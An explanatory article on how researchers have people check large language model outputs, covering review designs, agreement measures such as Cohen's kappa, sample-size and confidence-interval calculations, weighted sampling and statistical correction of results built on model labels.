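# Human evaluation of large language model outputs in research: methods, limits and who should do it

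## Where people check model outputs in research, and the terms used to measure it

In human evaluation of large language model outputs, people judge what a model has produced against a stated question or standard. A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the most likely continuation may be wrong. Researchers still give LLMs much of the work that research assistants once did, such as sorting articles into categories, copying figures out of papers or grading the answers of other models. They then rely on reviewers, meaning anyone who judges the results, to find out whether those results can support a published finding.

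In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and late 2025, and found 27 that prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks. In 47 of them the model labelled or coded data, and in the other three it simulated survey respondents. Most often the model's output went directly into the main analysis, where a labelling error becomes an error in the data behind the result. The count is narrow because it includes only uses that yield a number or a category.

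### From raw texts to a finding

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether newspapers report more protests in election years. It has 10,000 articles, too many to read, so a language model labels each one "protest" or "no protest". People check the labels on 200 articles, called the validation sample, and the other 9,800 labels enter the analysis unchecked. Labelling is only one part of the research pipeline, the steps from raw material to published finding, and people could also check at several others.

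The first check can come before the model labels anything. The team needs a codebook, the written rules for judging each item, such as whether a strike or a one-person vigil counts as a protest. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends coding a small random sample by hand at this stage to see how often the rules lead to a clear answer. This tests the codebook rather than the labeller, so the team needs this check whether people or models label the remaining items.

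A model may also have selected the 10,000 articles from a much larger set of archive search results by discarding those that were plainly irrelevant. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling in software engineering research, lists this kind of screening among six common set-ups. An article that the model wrongly discards never reaches the later checks, so someone has to look through the discards to find it.

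After labelling, the model might extract details from each protest article, such as the date or the size of the crowd. A reviewer compares each entry with the article, because reading the entries alone would not reveal a second protest that the model left out.

In studies of language models themselves, researchers may use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. This practice is now common in published work, and the grades are also model outputs that need checking. For example, safety researchers who test how chatbots respond to people with psychosis can collect more responses than clinicians have time to read, so they may have an LLM judge grade them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses criteria that include whether a response validates a delusion.

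Researchers also check analysis code. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, disclose that an AI coding tool helped with the code for their figures and that they reviewed all the code and its output. One wrong line of code can affect every number in a paper, whereas a wrong label affects one data point. Finally, researchers check written claims, which a model may have drafted and may have attached to sources that do not support them.

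### Blind labelling, assisted review and adjudication

At each of these points, the team has to decide what the reviewer sees. In blind labelling, reviewers judge an item without seeing the model's answer. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), for example, raters could not see the model's judgements or one another's, and they worked from the same prompt the model had received.

In assisted review, the reviewer sees the model's answer and accepts or corrects it. One version, described in *OLAF*, sends people only the model's low-confidence outputs, which saves effort but misses errors made with high confidence. Seeing the model's answer can also bias the reviewer towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in a controlled experiment.

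Adjudication settles disagreements between two reviewers or between a reviewer and the model, for example through a senior colleague's decision or a majority vote. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise keeping the original label, the revised label and the reason for the change when a correction is uncertain. Some teams use a fixed rule instead. In *Tiny Moves*, an error counted only if both human raters had flagged it independently, which reduces false alarms but misses errors that only one rater spotted.

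*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes from text, combined all of this. Annotators made a first judgement before seeing the model's output, and an expert later adjudicated a subset centred on disagreements. The model had identified some cases that people had overlooked, including an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. This design can miss items on which the person and the model made the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to bring them to the expert.

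### The judging tasks

Reviewers can answer quite different kinds of question about an output, and the choice fixes what the result can measure.

| Task | Example question | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does this article report a protest? | How often outputs meet one criterion |
| Category | Which of twelve event types does it report? | Which types the model confuses with which |
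| Rating scale | How complete is this summary, from 1 to 5? | The degree of a quality, as the reviewer perceives it |
| Pairwise choice | Which of these two summaries is better? | Relative preference, even if both are poor |
| Marking errors | Which words are wrong, and how badly? | The place, number and severity of errors |
| Claim check | Does the cited source support this sentence? | Support for each claim |

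Yes/no questions tend to produce good agreement between raters when the distinction is sharp, but they discard nuance, according to the review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Rating scales keep the nuance, but Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, argue that they record a reader's impression of an output, and that readers tend to assume fluent text is true. In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, they found 9 that used such scales to judge factual correctness and completeness. They propose splitting a text into single facts and checking each one. This works for correctness and completeness but not for coherence, which can't be judged from separate facts.

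Healthcare researchers usually use scales to evaluate model outputs. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that researchers used scales for relevance, comprehensiveness, clarity and empathy. For accuracy, some compared the output with reference labels, the human judgements that a study treats as correct. For reasoning, they recorded whether the output contained a logical error.

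In pairwise comparison, reviewers choose between two texts, so they don't have to decide what a "4" means. The text shown first may have an advantage, so presentation needs some care. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers read 30 pairs of anonymised texts in random order and picked one of five answers, from "A clearly better" through a tie to "B clearly better". They judged each pair twice, once on following instructions and once on writing quality.

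Translation researchers often have reviewers mark errors. Under the protocol in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators highlight each faulty stretch of a translation as a minor or major error, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five. Written anchors describe what the scores mean in practice. For example, 45 to 60 percent means the translation is usable only after substantial revision.

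Claim checking seems the most objective of these tasks. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, two evaluators independently marked 100 claims as supported or not supported by the cited source, and they agreed well. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an unsupported claim in an AI-written report, which gave February 2024 as the date the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon, while the government page it cited gave 3 November. In the same study, another claim gave the correct price of a company takeover but cited a page that had never existed. Reviewers therefore need to know whether they are checking that the cited source supports a claim or that the claim is true.

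Even when that is clear, checking claims has two limits. In *GANDR* (2026), a tool split legal answers into claims, which annotators then judged. The annotators could not notice claims the tool had dropped, so the reported recall is an upper bound. People also misjudge claims. *DeepFact* (2026) had PhD-level experts check claims from research reports in their own specialities, and they were right on 60.8 percent of hidden test claims with known answers. The claims had been chosen as important and risky, so experts would probably do better on ordinary ones.

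### Precision, recall and chance-corrected agreement

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each read the same 100 articles and flag the ones they think the model mislabeled. Each flags 10 articles, including 5 that both flag.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same verdict on 90 articles (5 + 85), so percent agreement is 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a third reviewer who flagged nothing would also agree with A on 90 articles.

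Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that the mix of verdicts would produce by luck. If A and B each flagged a random tenth of the articles, both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent and both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, an expected agreement of 82 percent. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the expected agreement *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

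A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the reviewer who flags nothing would get. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. By chance alone, A and B would disagree on 18 percent of articles. They actually disagree on 10 percent, a reduction of a little under half.

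Precision and recall apply when one set of labels serves as the reference. If we treat B's flags as correct, precision is the share of A's flags that are right, 5 out of 10. Recall is the share of B's flags that A found, also 5 out of 10. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is therefore 0.5. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 is what medical researchers call positive agreement.

The two measures are equal here only because A and B flagged equally often. Tai and Li had a model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve event types. For government attacks on civilians, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.46. The model was usually right when it applied this label, but it gave more than half of the attacks a different one. A count of attacks based on these labels would be about 54 percent of the reference count (0.46 divided by 0.85). Tai and Li drew their sample by event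 type, and precision depends on how common each type is, so the figure for the whole collection could differ.

Kappa also depends on the mix of flagged and unflagged articles. If A and B had each flagged 50 articles and still disagreed on 10, percent agreement would again be 90, but expected agreement would fall to 50 percent and kappa would rise to 0.80. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies. The usual labels for kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't adjust for the mix.

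Krippendorff's alpha applies the same logic to any number of reviewers, allows for missing labels and has versions for ordered scales. It calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all reviewers, with a small correction for sample size. For A and B, alpha is 0.45. Tai and Li cite two alphas for a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summit outcomes. The original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published rules reached about 0.43.

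None of these measures shows whether the model or the reference label is wrong. When the two differ, Tai and Li have a reviewer go back to the document and the codebook. A better model or prompt is needed only if the model broke a clear rule. The codebook may instead be vague or contradictory, or the reference label may be wrong.

### Estimating, correcting and validating

A research team that says it "had people check the outputs" may have done so for any of three purposes, and a check that works for one can be useless for another.

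To estimate an error rate, the team needs the 200 checked articles to represent all 10,000. If the team draws them at random and reviewers find 20 wrong labels, the best estimate is that 10 percent of all labels are wrong, and it hardly matters for this estimate which 20 articles were mislabeled. The margin of error depends on the sample size.

To correct individual outputs, the team fixes those 20 labels, which leaves roughly 980 wrong labels among the 9,800 that nobody read. Reviewers correct more errors when they check the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* suggests directing further review to texts on which several models disagree, because these also expose gaps in the codebook. But the error rate in a sample chosen for its difficulty is not a fair estimate for the whole collection.

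To validate an LLM judge, people grade a set of outputs that the judge has also graded. Comparing the grades gives two rates: sensitivity, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows why the judge's raw score is misleading without these rates. For example, if a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a model that answers correctly half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent, while a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy by 10 points and understates the stronger model's by 6, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24.

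A judge's agreement with people can be compared with how well people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge looking for rule violations in model responses agreed with human annotators 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). A judge can still agree well with people overall but poorly on particular criteria. In the psychosis study, three judges reached kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 against the human consensus, but values on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The creative-writing judge scored 0.54 on whether a text followed its instructions and 0.08 on quality. Only one person rated each pair in that study, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in taste that two human readers would also have shown.

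Researchers often validate a judge by checking whether it ranks competing systems in the same order as people do. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) recommend also reporting agreement on individual labels. They cite work on conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. Such a judge could be good enough for choosing between two chatbots but not for finding the specific answers that might hurt someone.

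## How many outputs to check, which ones, and by how many people

### How much a random sample can prove

Suppose reviewers check 200 protest labels picked at random from the 10,000 and find 10 errors. The best estimate is that 5 percent of all the labels are wrong. A different random 200 might have contained 6 errors or 15, so the team should also report a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Here the interval is 2.7 to 9.0 percent, or 270 to 900 wrong labels among the 10,000.

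These limits come from the Wilson interval. The more familiar Wald interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 2.0 to 8.0 percent for the same data. It is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent, where a good model's results lie. In simulations by Anglin (2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*), 95 percent Wald intervals from fewer than 50 cases often contained a high true value less than 90 percent of the time, and occasionally 60 percent or less. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals all remained reliable.

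If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the upper 95 percent limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. The limit is about 1.5 percent after 200 checks and 6 percent after 50. If 1.5 percent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 200 would still contain no errors about 5 percent of the time (0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.05). The Wald interval is misleading here because it has zero width when no errors are found, which implies that the error rate is exactly zero.

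| Labels checked | Errors found | 95 percent limits | Wrong labels possible in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | up to 6% | up to 600 |
| 200 | 0 | up to 1.5% | up to 150 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 270 to 900 |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 330 to 760 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.8% to 6.5% | 380 to 650 |

The number of outputs checked matters far more than the share of the collection they cover. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,000 of 97,696 election posts, and justified that number with simulation evidence that about 1 percent of a dataset is enough. But a random sample of 1,000 posts gives a margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points whether the collection holds 97,696 posts or ten million. Under a 1 percent rule, the protest team would check only 100 articles. If they found 5 errors, the interval for the error rate would run from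 2.2 to 11.2 percent.

It is better to base the number of checks on the precision the study needs. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, recommends a margin of error of 1 percentage point. With an expected accuracy of 96 percent, the standard formula gives about 1,430 checks for a collection of 50,000 lines and about 1,460 for one of 150,000. *IncompeBench* (2026), a music search benchmark, aimed for 5 points and assumed the worst case, *p* = 0.5, which gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385 checks. That margin applies to a single percentage from a simple random sample, but *IncompeBench* stratified its sample and reported precision separately for four relevance labels. If each label received a quarter of the checks, its worst-case margin was about 10 points.

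The formulas also assume that the team picks articles independently. If it first picked 20 newspapers and then checked ten articles from each, the sample would contain less information, because a model that makes errors on one article from a newspaper is likely to make errors on others. Anglin corrects for this with a design effect of 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the number of texts per source and ρ measures how similar the model's performance is within a source. With ρ = 0.1 and *B* = 10, the design effect is 1.9, so the 200 articles provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

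### Rare categories and rejected items

Suppose 200 of the articles, or 2 percent, report a hunger strike. A random sample of 200 articles contains about four of them. If the model labelled three of the four correctly, its recall for hunger strikes could be between 30 and 95 percent. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points requires 99 true cases, even at 90 percent confidence. The team has to label 396 texts to find that many if a quarter of the texts belong to the category, and 4,950 if 2 percent do.

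Reviewers could look instead at the articles that the model labelled as hunger strikes. Say there are 150 and 135 are right, a precision of 90 percent. Recall depends on the hunger strikes among the other 9,850 articles, which nobody has read. Even if reviewers check 200 of those and find none, the rule of three allows for 148 missed articles, so recall could be as low as 135 / (135 + 148), or 48 percent. (In this example it is really 68 percent.)

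A sample of rejected items has to be read carefully too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to search conference papers for studies with human evaluation. By majority vote, the models judged 3,620 papers to be about generating long texts. They accepted 1,891 as containing human evaluation and rejected the other 1,729. The researchers inspected a random 50 of the rejected papers, found human evaluation in 3, and reported a false negative rate of around 6 percent.

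The 6 percent is the share of rejections that were wrong, which statisticians call the false omission rate. Its 95 percent interval is about 2 to 16 percent. The best estimate is therefore 104 wrongly rejected papers, but there could be from 36 to 280. The false negative rate is the share of all papers containing human evaluation that were rejected. If no paper was wrongly accepted, that rate is 104 / (1,891 + 104), or 5.2 percent.

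The two rates are close here only because the models accepted about half of the papers. If they had accepted 500, and 6 percent of the 3,120 rejections had been wrong, they would have missed 187 of 687 relevant papers, a false negative rate of 27 percent. Neither rate includes relevant papers that the models had already discarded as not being about long texts.

### Choosing which outputs to check

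Stratified sampling takes a set number of items from each group, so that small groups get enough checks. Suppose the model labelled 1,000 articles "protest" and 9,000 "no protest", and reviewers check 100 of each. They find 12 errors in the first group and 3 in the second. The raw error rate of 15 in 200, or 7.5 percent, is too high an estimate for the whole collection, because "protest" articles make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the collection.

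The team can correct this with inverse-probability weighting because it knows each article's chance of selection. A checked "protest" label had a 1 in 10 chance and stands for 10 articles, while a checked "no protest" label stands for 90. The estimated number of wrong labels is therefore 12 × 10 + 3 × 90 = 390, or 3.9 percent. From the same sample, the team can estimate that 880 protests were labelled correctly and 270 were missed, which gives a recall of 77 percent. Because the sample contains only three missed protests, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 91 percent.

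A team that wants to correct errors needs a way to find the riskiest outputs. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared several ways on 46,479 machine translations from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. Reviewing a random fifth of the translations would catch a fifth of the major errors. Reviewing the fifth that differed most from other models' translations would catch an estimated 41 percent, and reviewing the fifth with the rarest wording in the source text would catch 49 percent. Choosing the fifth by a weighted mix of both signals would catch 61 percent.

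Scores from strong LLM judges worked better still. In a sample of 3,000 translations, the lowest-scored fifth contained 95 percent of the major errors, compared with 71 percent for the mix. The 95 percent is probably too high, since the three models that gave the scores were also used to decide which translations were wrong. Among 500 translations that Metzger labelled by hand, the lowest-scored fifth contained 74 percent of the major errors. Disagreement between the judges predicted errors less well than their average score did. Judges can also disagree because a passage is ambiguous, even when none of them is mistaken.

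Any such ranking misses some errors. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model criticised its own labels and people reviewed the most suspicious ones. When people checked only as many labels as there were errors, some errors remained, and models later trained on those labels performed slightly worse. Checking an extra 10 percent nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets.

A targeted sample also exaggerates the error rate unless the researchers reweight it. Metzger's 3,000 translations were the 500 riskiest and 500 from each of five lower-risk bands. The judges found major errors in 6.9 percent of the sample, which corresponds to 2.9 percent of the whole collection after reweighting. The riskiest 500 had an error rate of 28 percent but contained only about a tenth of all major errors.

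Researchers sometimes report only the unweighted figure. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of psychological risk factors in chatbot conversations, a human annotator agreed with 92.4 percent of a model's labels. The researchers had oversampled rare positive cases and note that the figure doesn't describe accuracy in the population.

Reweighting works only if every item had some chance of selection. A team that checks only low-confidence labels learns nothing about the confident ones, however it weights the results. It could reserve some checks for random articles, but the chances of selection shouldn't be too uneven. If an article with a 1 in 500 chance of selection turns out to be mislabelled, it adds 500 errors to the estimate, or 5 percentage points in a collection of 10,000.

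This is why a method that finds errors well can give a poor estimate of how common they are. In simulations in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), having people check the items on which LLM judges disagreed gave markedly less precise estimates than random checking with the same number of labels. Choosing items on which the judges were uncertain did about as well as random checking. The best rule checked items more often when their human label was hard to predict, and needed about 10 percent fewer labels.

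### Stopping when the sample is large enough

Reviewers often work in batches, and stopping as soon as the results look good can make the error rate seem lower than it is. If the true error rate is 6 percent, a batch of 50 labels has less than a 5 percent chance of containing no errors, but there is a 37 percent chance that at least one of ten such batches will contain none. A team that stopped at its first error-free batch and applied the rule of three to that batch alone would too often conclude that the error rate was below 6 percent. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem because they assume a sample size fixed in advance.

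Anytime-valid methods let the team stop checking whenever it likes. They produce a new interval after every check, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. One way to build the intervals is to imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a candidate error rate, say 5 percent. If 5 percent is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the gambler reaches that sum, the team rules out 5 percent. The team tests other candidate rates the same way, and the interval is made up of those it hasn't ruled out.

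*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. The method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier anytime-valid method. Most of the saving came from a better way of calculating the interval, since the new method needed only 814 checks even when labels were selected at random. The rest came from choosing labels from groups where the error rate was still uncertain.

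Being able to stop early usually means more checks are needed. On two of the four datasets, the method needed about twice as many checks as a conventional fixed-size sample, though the comparison gave the conventional method the true variance, which a real team wouldn't know.

The effect of errors on the final result may matter more than how often they occur. In the Kenyan data, the original labels implied a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common species may change the score very little. Across five such tests, Lin and colleagues needed 36 to 71 percent fewer checks when they chose them by their likely effect on the final score than when they chose them at random.

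Gao and colleagues applied the same principle to LLM judges. To estimate how often a judge agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Their guarantee depends on choosing items at random with known probabilities, not on the judges being accurate, so a team has to fix and record each item's probability before anyone labels it.

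### What additional reviewers add

Two people may give the same summary different scores, and averaging the scores reduces this noise. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value on which reviewers would agree on average, with variance *T* across items, and an independent personal error with variance *E*. The reliability of one reviewer is *r*<sub>1</sub> = *T* / (*T* + *E*), the share of the variation that reflects real differences between items. Averaging *k* reviewers divides the error variance by *k*, so reliability becomes *T* / (*T* + *E*/*k*). Written in terms of *r*<sub>1</sub>, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

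*r*<sub>k</sub> = *k* *r*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*<sub>1</sub>)

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease without knowing which chatbot had written them. For empathy, reliability was 0.552 for one rater and 0.860 for the average of five. The formula gives the same five-rater figure from the single-rater one, 5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 0.860, and it matches the other five scales to within 0.001. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the study calculated both coefficients from the same ratings, using statistics related by exactly this equation.

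The formula can also fill in the panel sizes the study did not report. The table compares empathy with EQIP, a 20-item checklist for patient information.

| Raters averaged | Reliability, empathy | Reliability, EQIP checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reported) | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 5 (reported) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Yu and colleagues treated 0.75 as acceptable. One rater is enough for the checklist by that standard, while empathy needs three.

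Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. The formula counts these errors as part of *T*, so they make the ratings look more reliable. All five raters in the kidney study were clinicians. If clinicians tend to see warmth in answers that patients would find cold, adding five more clinicians would only make the wrong score more stable.

Taking a majority vote can make errors more likely on items that mislead most reviewers. If three independent reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance of judging a misleading item correctly, the majority has about a 35 percent chance.

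### More items or more reviewers?

With enough money for 400 judgements, the protest team could have one person check each of 400 articles or two people check each of 200. Checking 400 articles gives a more precise estimate of an average. The variance of that estimate is *T*/*N* + *E*/(*NK*), where *N* is the number of articles, *K* is the number of reviewers per article, *T* is the variance of true scores across articles, and *E* is the variance of reviewers' errors. The budget fixes *NK*, so only increasing *N* reduces the variance.

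Some experiments support spreading ratings across more items instead of collecting several per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that system rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few labels predict the votes of a whole panel. At all 15 labeling budgets tested, spreading labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items. A second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first.

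*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concludes that using fewer items and collecting more ratings of each can make comparisons between models more reproducible.

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear what is being measured. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real safety and toxicity ratings to simulate comparisons between a model and a deliberately worsened copy. For toxic comments, one rater per comment was best when they scored models against the most common human label. When they scored models on how closely the models reproduced the spread of human opinion, which a single rating can't show, and allowed for the same people having rated whole batches of comments, the best number ranged from 4 to 40 raters per comment, depending on the measure.

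Pandita and colleagues also warn against treating ratings as independent when the same people judge many items. In one test with 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they accounted for who had given each rating.

A pilot study can help researchers choose between checking more outputs and having more people rate each one. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to evaluate explanations of individual neurons, plotted expected error against cost and chose 90 inputs per neuron with two raters each. The best number of raters depended on the method for combining ratings, so these numbers may not suit another project.

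A second reviewer also helps when errors are rare, because one reviewer's false alarms can then greatly inflate the measured error rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of correct labels and overlook 5 percent of wrong ones. A model with a true error rate of 5 percent will then appear to have a rate of 9.5 percent, and checking more articles won't fix that. Having a second person recheck every flagged label removes most of the false alarms, but the overlooked errors remain.

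### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both missed

When two people independently check the same outputs for errors, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose A finds 20 errors, B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A found two thirds of B's errors. If A is equally good at finding the rest, A's 20 errors are two thirds of the total, so the total is 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so they missed about 5.

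This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to counts of fish in 1896 and waterfowl in 1930, and software inspectors later adopted it to estimate undiscovered defects. It fails if the lists have nothing in common, because the estimate is then infinite, or if one list contains all of the other, because it then implies that nothing is missing. Chapman's version, (*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>B</sub> + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, where *m* is the number found by both, works better with small counts. For A and B it gives 29.5, with a 95 percent interval whose upper limit is about 36, so they could have missed 11 errors instead of 5.

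False alarms push the estimate up. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares them to misread genetic samples in wildlife surveys, which create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If 4 of A's 20 errors are not real errors, and B flagged none of those 4, the estimate should be 16 × 15 / 10 = 24, not 30. The team should decide which flagged errors are real on both lists before comparing them.

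The estimate of total errors is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same ones. If neither reads Spanish, errors in Spanish articles appear on neither list and are left out of the estimate. The estimate is also too low, though usually by less, when some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose there are 20 obvious errors that each reviewer catches 80 percent of the time and 20 subtle ones that each catches 20 percent of the time. On average each reviewer finds 20 errors, with 13.6 in common, and the formula gives about 29 (20 × 20 / 13.6) instead of 40. The obvious errors make up most of the overlap, so both reviewers look more thorough than they are.

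Reviewers can't detect this problem from their lists. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out in its review of the method that any estimate depends on an assumption about how the lists are related, which the data cannot test. Reviewers can at least avoid making the problem worse by working separately, since a reviewer who has seen the other's list will tend to find the same errors. Even then, the estimate of 30 is more likely to be too low than too high.

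## Using a checked sample to correct results built on model labels

A team that has checked 200 of 10,000 model-labeled articles can use those checks to estimate how far the model's errors have shifted the result, and then subtract that shift. Fixing only the wrong labels among the 200 would barely change the result.

### How an accurate model can produce a false finding

Suppose the protest team has 5,000 articles from election years and 5,000 from other years, and a quarter of each group report a protest. The correct finding is no difference between the groups. The model misses a few protests in both groups. It also mistakes some campaign rallies for protests, more often in election years.

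| | Election years | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that report a protest | 1,250 (25%) | 1,250 (25%) |
| Protests the model finds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Other articles it labels "protest" | 450 | 250 |
| All articles it labels "protest" | 1,600 (32%) | 1,400 (28%) |

The model labels about 91 percent of the articles correctly, yet its labels show a false difference of 4 percentage points between the two groups, with a *p*-value of about 0.00001. Labelling more articles would make the problem worse, because the *p*-value would fall while the false difference stayed the same size. If the model had made these errors equally often in both groups, they would only have shrunk a real difference, as an inaccurate LLM judge shrinks the measured gap between two models.

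In a simulated regression in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90 percent accuracy produced 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) reports a reversed result in real data. Headlines that use words such as "expert" or "proven" appeared more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern when the model did the labeling, but less likely when people did. The model agreed with people better on this subject (kappa 0.57) than on the other two in the study.

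### Correcting a share

Prediction-powered inference combines model labels for every item with human labels for a random sample. To estimate a share, the team takes the model's average over all *N* items and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the *n* checked items:

corrected share = (1/*N*) Σ *M*<sub>i</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*H*<sub>i</sub> − *M*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *M* is the model's label and *H* is the human label, with 1 for "protest" and 0 for "no protest". The model labels 30 percent of the 10,000 articles "protest". In the random sample of 200, it labels 62 articles "protest" and people label 52. Both give that label to 48 articles, only the model gives it to 14, and only people give it to 4. The average of *H* − *M* is therefore (4 − 14)/200, or −5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 30 percent gives a corrected share of 25 percent.

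The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the differences. Their variance is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875, which gives a standard error of √(0.0875/200), or 2.1 percentage points.

| Estimate | Protest share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29 to 31% |
| 200 human labels alone | 26% | 20 to 32% |
| Model labels corrected with the 200 | 25% | 21 to 29% |

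The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and misses the true share of 25 percent because it allows for chance but not for the model's errors. The corrected interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone because the model and the reviewers usually agree, so most of the differences between their labels are zero. The team would need about 440 human labels to match the corrected interval's precision without the model.

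If the model's labels often disagree with the reviewers', the correction can widen the interval. Suppose the model and the reviewers still mark 62 and 52 articles, but only 20 articles are marked by both. The corrected share is again 25 percent, but the interval runs from about 17 to 33 percent, wider than with human labels alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the model's labels by a number λ wherever they appear in the formula. Setting λ to 1 leaves the formula unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the model's labels. They choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval, a step they call power tuning. For a share, this λ is roughly the slope from regressing the human labels on the model's.

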